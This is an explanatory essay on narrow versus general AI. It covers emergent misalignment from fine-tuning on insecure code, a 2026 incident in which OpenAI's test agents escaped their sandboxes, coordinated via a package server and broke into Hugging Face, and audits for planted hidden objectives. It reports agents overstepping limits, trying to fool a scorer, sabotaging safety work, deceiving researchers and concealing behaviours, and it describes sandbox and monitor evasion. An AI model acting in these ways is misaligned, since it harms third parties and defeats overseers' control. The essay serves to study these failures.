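Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, people would use many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of one general agent. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own. Drexler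 argues that general agents would then offer people little extra value.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent this combination by limiting the computation developers may use and increasing their liability for harm. Developers could still build what he calls tool AI, powerful systems that lack at least one of the three properties. A driverless car can be autonomous and intelligent as long as it only drives, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent if a person decides what to do with its answers.

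The writer Gwern Branwen had already given reasons to doubt that such a line would hold, in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay responds to an earlier suggestion that AI should only give advice and leave people to act on it. Branwen argues that a company that lets its system act will tend to beat one that doesn't, because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. He also argues that agents will be more capable, because a system that can choose which calculations to make, which data to learn from and which experiments to run will learn faster than one that waits for instructions.

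Events since then mostly support his economic argument. The developers of all nine models in the table now supply software that lets their models act as agents, and CheatBench ran each model in its developer's software. Turning a language model into an agent required only a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, not a new kind of model. A language model offered only as a tool is therefore unlikely to remain one, since anyone with access to it can write such a program.

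The argument about capability gives less reason to abandon narrow systems, because a program can have a lot of freedom in its own calculations without any control over other people's files. AlphaGo's search selected which lines to examine, which made it far stronger, but the only thing it could do outside its calculations was place a stone or pass.

Branwen also argues against tools, not narrow systems. Waymo's passengers want a car that drives itself, and a system that only drives can provide that. A market can reward autonomy without rewarding breadth, at least where a job is large enough to cover the cost of its own system. For the many small jobs in an office, one general agent is likely to be cheaper than hundreds of separate services.

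Drexler's services would also need something to coordinate them. If a general agent does this, the narrowness of the services offers little protection. A model in Palisade's experiment, for example, ran its own copy of Stockfish, a safe, narrow service, as part of a plan that nobody wanted. People could coordinate the services instead, but with the disadvantage that Branwen describes. Drexler would answer by dividing the coordination into bounded tasks as well and having separate services check each other's work, which is plausible for designing a circuit but harder for a job whose steps nobody can list beforehand.

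An easier compromise is to keep the general model but limit what it can do. Palisade could have stored the game on a machine that the models had no permission to change, which would have protected the board without any instruction about fair play. This works well for chess because a player only needs to send moves. But a coding agent must be able to change files to be useful. Restrictions also fail if the agent can get around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

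## Fine-tuning on insecure code

The models in Palisade's experiment misbehaved at chess, the task they were given. A developer who trains a model to behave badly at one task may find that it also behaves badly at others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, meaning code with flaws that a hacker could exploit. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers, who first reported the result in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

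### The experiment and its controls

The training set held 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the reply is code with a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, which it had rarely done before.

The researchers discovered the model's broader misalignment by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They were studying how well language models can describe their own behaviour, so they asked the model to rate itself. It gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values 40, which made them wonder whether it was misaligned. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm. But when they told it they were bored, it suggested taking expired medicine, and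 when they asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. However, the researchers had selected those eight questions, and Quanta Magazine reports that the rate was 5.9% on a larger set.

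Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws and gave an innocent reason, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples also gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. It seems to matter that the user in the original examples had not asked for flawed code and might unknowingly use it.

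The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with jailbroken models, which they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The jailbroken models helped with those requests but did not become hostile in response to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so its training had not simply removed its safeguards.

The effect was stronger when a question looked like the training data. Asking the model to answer in the form of Python code made misaligned answers more common, and some models that had seemed unaffected began to give them. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences that often included 666, 911 and other numbers with bad associations. The model gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as those sequences.

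### Did researchers foresee it?

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the outcome. Each participant got a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, described the survey's method in posts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

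Although Evans calls it only "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, it is better evidence than people's memories of what they expected. After the announcement, a number of people on Twitter said that the result was obvious, but a result can easily seem obvious to someone who has just read it.

Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it might be very good news, because it suggests that a model's different kinds of good behaviour, including writing secure code, are linked.

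In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one of Nature's referees was less impressed, citing earlier work that found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests. If one direction controls refusal on every topic, narrow training could plausibly undo refusal on every topic. The researchers replied that their model had not lost its refusals. They seem right, but the earlier work makes it less strange that a small internal change could affect many topics at once.

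The researchers could predict how the model would respond to coding requests, because they had trained it on 6,000 of them. They did not foresee how the training would change the way it chose its other answers. They avoid saying that the model acquired a harmful goal, because its bad answers do not seem to serve any particular purpose.

### Personas

One possible explanation was that fine-tuning had reversed the model's safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this on a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had no such training. That version also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, so the effect doesn't depend on safety training.

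A more promising explanation is based on the personas, or kinds of character, that a language model learns to imitate from human writing, including the helpful assistant. Evans argues that fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model towards a persona that would write such code. That persona is more likely to be generally malicious than to be one that writes malicious Python but is otherwise kind, because the second kind hardly ever appears in the text the model learned from.

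Some invented numbers show how this could work. They treat training as if it revised the probability of each persona by Bayes' rule.

| Persona | Probability before training | Chance of writing flawed code unasked | Probability after three examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 99% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Malicious in general | 0.99% | 80% | 99% |
| Malicious only when coding | 0.01% | 80% | 1% |

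The examples make the helpful persona much less likely, but they don't change the relative odds of the two malicious personas, which would write the same code. The generally malicious persona was 99 times as likely as the other at the start, and it still is at the end. If a user asks for flawed code for a class, all three personas might supply it equally often. In that case the probabilities do not change, which fits the control experiment.

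The calculation overstates the effect, since the real model answered normally most of the time. Evans describes the outcome as a mixture, in which the model sometimes answers as the helpful persona and sometimes as a malicious one. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) also points out that the training set contained no examples of good behaviour on other topics, so nothing in it kept the model's answers on those topics from changing.

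In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in misaligned models and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. They identified ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed theirs. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour.

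The feature was also active in models that the OpenAI team had trained on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When the team rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A reward is a number and carries much less information than a written example, so the team infers that the training drew on something the models had already learned.

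*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Other results fit the explanation less well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and finds that the behaviour depended on minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on harmless preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training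 on scatological ones. An earlier study reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. If harmless data can produce misaligned answers, malice in the examples cannot be the whole cause, at least where the rates are this low.

### Why a bad value in Deep Blue could only spoil its chess

Deep Blue's team also changed its behaviour by adjusting numbers. Before the 1997 rematch, for example, they raised the values for pawns sheltering a king. Raising them too far would have affected play elsewhere on the board too. Deep Blue might have declined a good exchange on the other side to keep a pawn in front of its king.

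A wrong value could only make Deep Blue play worse chess, because chess was all it did. So when grandmaster Joel Benjamin played test games against it, he was testing the only behavior the value could affect. Someone who fine-tunes a language model to write code will naturally test its code, but may never ask it for advice about boredom or marriage, or what it would do as ruler of the world.

Shared weights let a change spread through a system, and the system's breadth determines how far it can go. Each of Deep Blue's values belonged to a separate feature that its designers had named, whereas a neural network, even a narrow one, uses the same weights for many purposes. If someone fine-tuned AlphaZero on bad moves in one opening, its play in other openings would probably suffer too, but the harm would be limited to chess.

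The effect may also require broad knowledge. Evans suggests that weaker models react less to insecure code because they understand less of what is wrong with it. A model has to recognise that the code is flawed, and that the user didn't ask for the flaw and may be fooled into using the code.

### How often it happens

The effect was stronger in OpenAI's more capable models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while GPT-4o mini gave almost none unless someone asked it to answer in code. In smaller models, training on bad advice seems to cause misalignment more often than training on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% after training on bad medical advice, 35% for financial advice and 27% for sports advice, on questions outside those subjects.

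Other researchers found much less misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested twelve models with public weights and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which the misalignment rate was well below 1%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that misaligned answers from its Qwen2.5-32B models were rare but covered a broad range of subjects.

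Newer models may be less susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models with public weights, and the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. But the trend did not hold across all eight, and two lost enough ability during training that some of their bad answers may have been plain mistakes.

The rate also varies between questions, so choosing different ones can change the headline figure a lot. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that tries to predict from the training data which kinds of misbehaviour will appear in a given model. Such forecasts could warn a developer before training, but researchers began making them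 only after an accident had shown them what to look for.

Few developers would train a model on insecure code by mistake, but a model learning to cheat on coding tasks is a more realistic danger. Evans told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it on the code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. In a similar experiment by OpenAI, deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but the model did not become broadly misaligned.

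Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. A chatbot that announces its wish to enslave people is easy to notice. But Evans considers even a 5% rate of lying or sabotage unacceptable, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps would have many chances to do either.

### Counter-measures

The effect can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it further on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead cut the rate to 0.5%.

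Mixing good examples into the original training set helps too. In OpenAI's tests, misaligned answers appeared only when about 75% of the code examples were insecure, or 25% of the health examples were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. Developers might therefore use the feature's activity as an early warning, if they already know which feature to watch.

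Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would, after tracking how insecure code and misaligned answers developed during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that it usually did, while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the intended task. Training in smaller steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that started out better behaved because they had learned from extra text about well-behaved AI still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad data.

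A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions may still give them to other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three treatments: adding good examples to the training set, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, much like the request for a security class. All three reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but when a prompt resembled the original bad examples, the treated models could be as broadly misaligned as untreated ones.

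Good answers on other subjects in the training data are evidence against the invented persona that is malicious in general, but not against the one that is malicious only when coding. A developer who adds such answers may therefore get a model that behaves well in all tests except those that resemble the bad training data.

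## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave alarming answers, but they only answered questions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second after spending six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report.

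### The test and its isolation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and let many agents run for days.

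OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the other attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and OpenAI's designers assumed that it was cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents sometimes needed software packages, which OpenAI let them get from a shared internal server. This server could fetch files from outside and did not keep the agents apart.

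Many of the tasks were also impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The figures may differ because a model can sometimes get the right flag by another route.

### How the agents came to work together

An agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the package server, and late on 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

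They soon divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the first agent's notes, and METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It made some agents recruiters, and these recruiters persuaded agents with little time left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. The agents also adopted rules about who owned a job and who could veto a plan, but these rules did not always work. For example, one agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

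Much of this effort was based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target program. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up. According to METR, they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

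### What they did to Hugging Face

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test. On 10 July, one of them found users' login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to get further into its systems. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's server processes, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

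Both companies had some warning, but OpenAI had it much earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file. |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such notes, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They advise that it need not stop. |
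| 5 July | After the server fails, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of it, and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests with a rebuilt server. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A new security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |
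| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it found that they had collected some credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

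### What OpenAI could have predicted

The agents could do more than OpenAI believed. A sandbox is meant to limit agents to harmless actions, as the rules of chess limited Deep Blue. Unlike those rules, a sandbox is software and can have bugs, and OpenAI was using this one to hold agents whose skill at finding software flaws it wanted to measure. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI closed the holes it had found, but the agents reached the internet by another route within a day of the restart.

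Nobody foresaw the agents' specific actions. Even the agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and METR found that many just hoped to find something useful. But OpenAI had good reason to expect actions of this kind, because its agents had already left notes for each other, reached the internet and taken over the package server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier actions as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

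The result would have been hard to predict too. An observer who knew that the agents were capable of passing and wanted to pass might have expected them to pass, much as the amateur expects Deep Blue to win. By 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Many had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. The agents already had an answer but did not use it because they held a false belief about the scoring. To predict this, an observer would have needed to know what they believed as well as what they wanted.

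### What were the agents after?

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR judged the scorer to be the main motive in about 60% of cases, and solutions or records in about 30%.

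These numbers are uncertain. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them, and it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The same model had powered some of the attackers. METR found that the model often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that the model had misled METR. The classifications also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always match what a model does next.

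OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Fortune (2026) had described the motive similarly in July. This would be specification gaming, like the altered chess games in Palisade's experiment. METR's account seems somewhat better supported, because the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no honest solution. But 89 of 100 agents were also interested in solutions or records, so the two accounts overlap a lot.

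A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, suggests a simpler explanation. In the commenter's view, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and talking to other agents or influencing the scorer became useful for that. Some agents also seem to have joined the attack because others had. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If imitation was important, knowing each agent's aim would not have been enough to predict what the group would do.

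On most of these readings, the agents put a passing score ahead of doing the task as instructed. OpenAI had unintentionally encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company discovered only afterwards that it had rewarded some behavior it had not meant to reward.

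### How often agents go out of bounds

If OpenAI had measured average rates beforehand, it could have predicted which tasks would cause trouble, though not what kind of trouble. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussion.

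In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and made up identities to win over its maintainer. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. Even so, a tester planning another hundred similar runs should expect several incidents and prepare for them. The institute also found that some of its tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended.

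A failure rate measured on agents working alone would have been a poor predictor of the July attack. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents that OpenAI launched. But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, it could tell all the others, so the failures came in a group, as they did when three Waymo cars entered the same road closure.

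Hardly any agents tried to stop what was happening. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Faulty containment or the nature of general agents?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. There is good evidence that better containment would have prevented it. The agents shared a server through which they could reach the outside world, and staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to it. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that its models'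 tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym can be more than 100 times lower when they run with the software and instructions it gives customers.

That last result comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. Even a large reduction may not be enough. Suppose 4% of agents attack outside systems in the test version and 0.04% in the customer version. Among 30,000 agents, about 12 would still attack. In July, just one agent started the main message board, and just one found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

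Similar things happened elsewhere on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, which is the best evidence that the problem lies in the agents themselves. OpenAI's agents first tried to get out through the package server in May, when one of them could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. In June, according to the Australian prime minister, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare spending ran into obstacles and got into four government systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found public information from a financial regulator and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

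Other companies have had this problem too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed other organisations' platforms. METR says that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

The agents' breadth of ability clearly mattered. They could combine knowledge of software, networks and the test's own documentation, and could explain their discoveries to each other. KataGo could have run in the same sandbox for years without threatening anyone. But breadth alone doesn't explain why the agents used their abilities as they did. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general model, of about the same size as the research model, yet only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. This comparison is only suggestive because it doesn't account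 for how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, but it fits OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded persistence and the use of forbidden shortcuts.

The containment explanation fits the events of that week well. It is less convincing for the whole year, because agents went out of bounds in several environments and on ordinary tasks. A more careful company might have kept these agents away from Hugging Face, but it would still have had to contain agents that searched for a way out whenever a task was impossible.

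### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI shut down the research model after the attack. Condon reports that the company also halted development of its models for the first time that summer. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

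Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and, in its tests, found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

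OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. A test of ability alone could have missed these tendencies. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation.

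## An audit for a hidden objective

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted designers to verify what a general system is trying to do. Otherwise, designers would be like an engineer who vouches for an airplane without knowing how it will fly. They required that the check never pass an unsafe system. They thought inspecting a system's design might show that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical, though nobody could predict which solution it would find.

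Researchers can now try this on a small scale. They train a language model to have a secret aim or habit, then see whether someone who doesn't know the secret can find it.

### Planting a secret and looking for it

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be from about 19% to 99%. In a later test by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on evaluations, and auditors who could only question the models from outside could not identify which ones.

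Tests like these need skilled people with time to spare, and a team that has learned a model's hidden objective cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and used a language model to investigate them. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

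The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the model behave this way, which was enough to make the model do it. At first, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers then trained them not to confess by showing them replies with the confession removed. This worked better when they also penalised the original confessions.

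The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It examined every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | The model continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
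| User sampling with varied prompts | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | The investigator supplies the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | The investigator reads conversations that another automated auditor has held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity in a direction linked with honest answers | 22.3% |

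In the three most successful versions, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the tool. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

One model favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's part of a conversation, exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it had been planted. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

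Looking inside the models helped less than Bostrom and Yudkowsky might have hoped. The best tools across all 56 models didn't examine their internals. Looking inside did help with a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation. The investigator identified that bias in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that OpenAI used to find its "toxic persona" feature. Two of the tools that only needed varied prompts succeeded in 15.

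### What a clean audit is worth

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. On models that had learned from documents, text completion with varied prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from demonstrations and been penalised for confessing. On those, the tools succeeded 22% of the time on average, and none beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

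This is a problem for a developer who wants to know how good an audit is. A secret that a model learned from documents may be easy to find because the model can be made to produce similar text. If a model picks up an aim by accident while earning rewards on coding tasks, it has no such documents to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their models best resembles a future one with a real hidden aim. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

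Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit never flags a model without one. If the audit detects 87% of the models that have one, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 1.4%. If it detects 22%, the chance falls only to 8%.

Even this is too favourable, because the investigator always makes ten guesses and every model in AuditBench has something to find. The benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. This matters because honesty steering often made models report misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In a real audit nobody knows the answer in advance, so a developer with ten suspicions would have to test them all.

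Finding evidence was also easier than understanding it. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, so these success rates may understate what audits can do now, though a more capable model may also be better at hiding things.

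### What past behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an auditor could learn just by watching a system for long enough, under generous assumptions. They assume that the system uses an internal model of causes and effects to choose whatever it expects to score highest, and that it knows exactly how likely each result of each decision is in the setting where it is watched. They also assume that observers can see the system's situations, its decisions and the resulting scores.

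The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the first setting, a hospital, the AI treats patients as they come. In the second, every patient also takes a drug that controls blood pressure. The observers want to predict which treatment the AI will choose in the second setting.

The table describes five equally common types of patient. The last two columns give two world models that the AI might have.

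| Patient type | Blood pressure already controlled | Works in the hospital | Works with the second drug, according to model 1 | Works with the second drug, according to model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | no | B | neither | A |
| 3 | no | A | B | A |
| 4 | yes | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | no | neither | B | A |
| Total for A | | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
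| Total for B | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both models fit everything that happens in the hospital, where B is better. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 will choose B and an AI with model 2 will choose A. However many hospital patients the observers watch, they cannot tell which model the AI has, so they cannot predict its choice, even though they know its aim and it makes no mistakes about the hospital.

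They can at least set limits. Patients whose blood pressure was already under control show what each treatment does in that condition. For everyone else, the observers have to allow for the best and the worst. They can be sure that the AI will reject A only if B's worst case beats A's best case:

*P*(B works, pressure controlled) > *P*(A works, pressure controlled) + *P*(pressure not controlled),

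where all three probabilities come from the hospital. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6, so they cannot rule out A. The same reasoning shows that they cannot rule out B either. According to the AI's model, B's success rate could be anything from 0.4 below A's to 0.8 above it.

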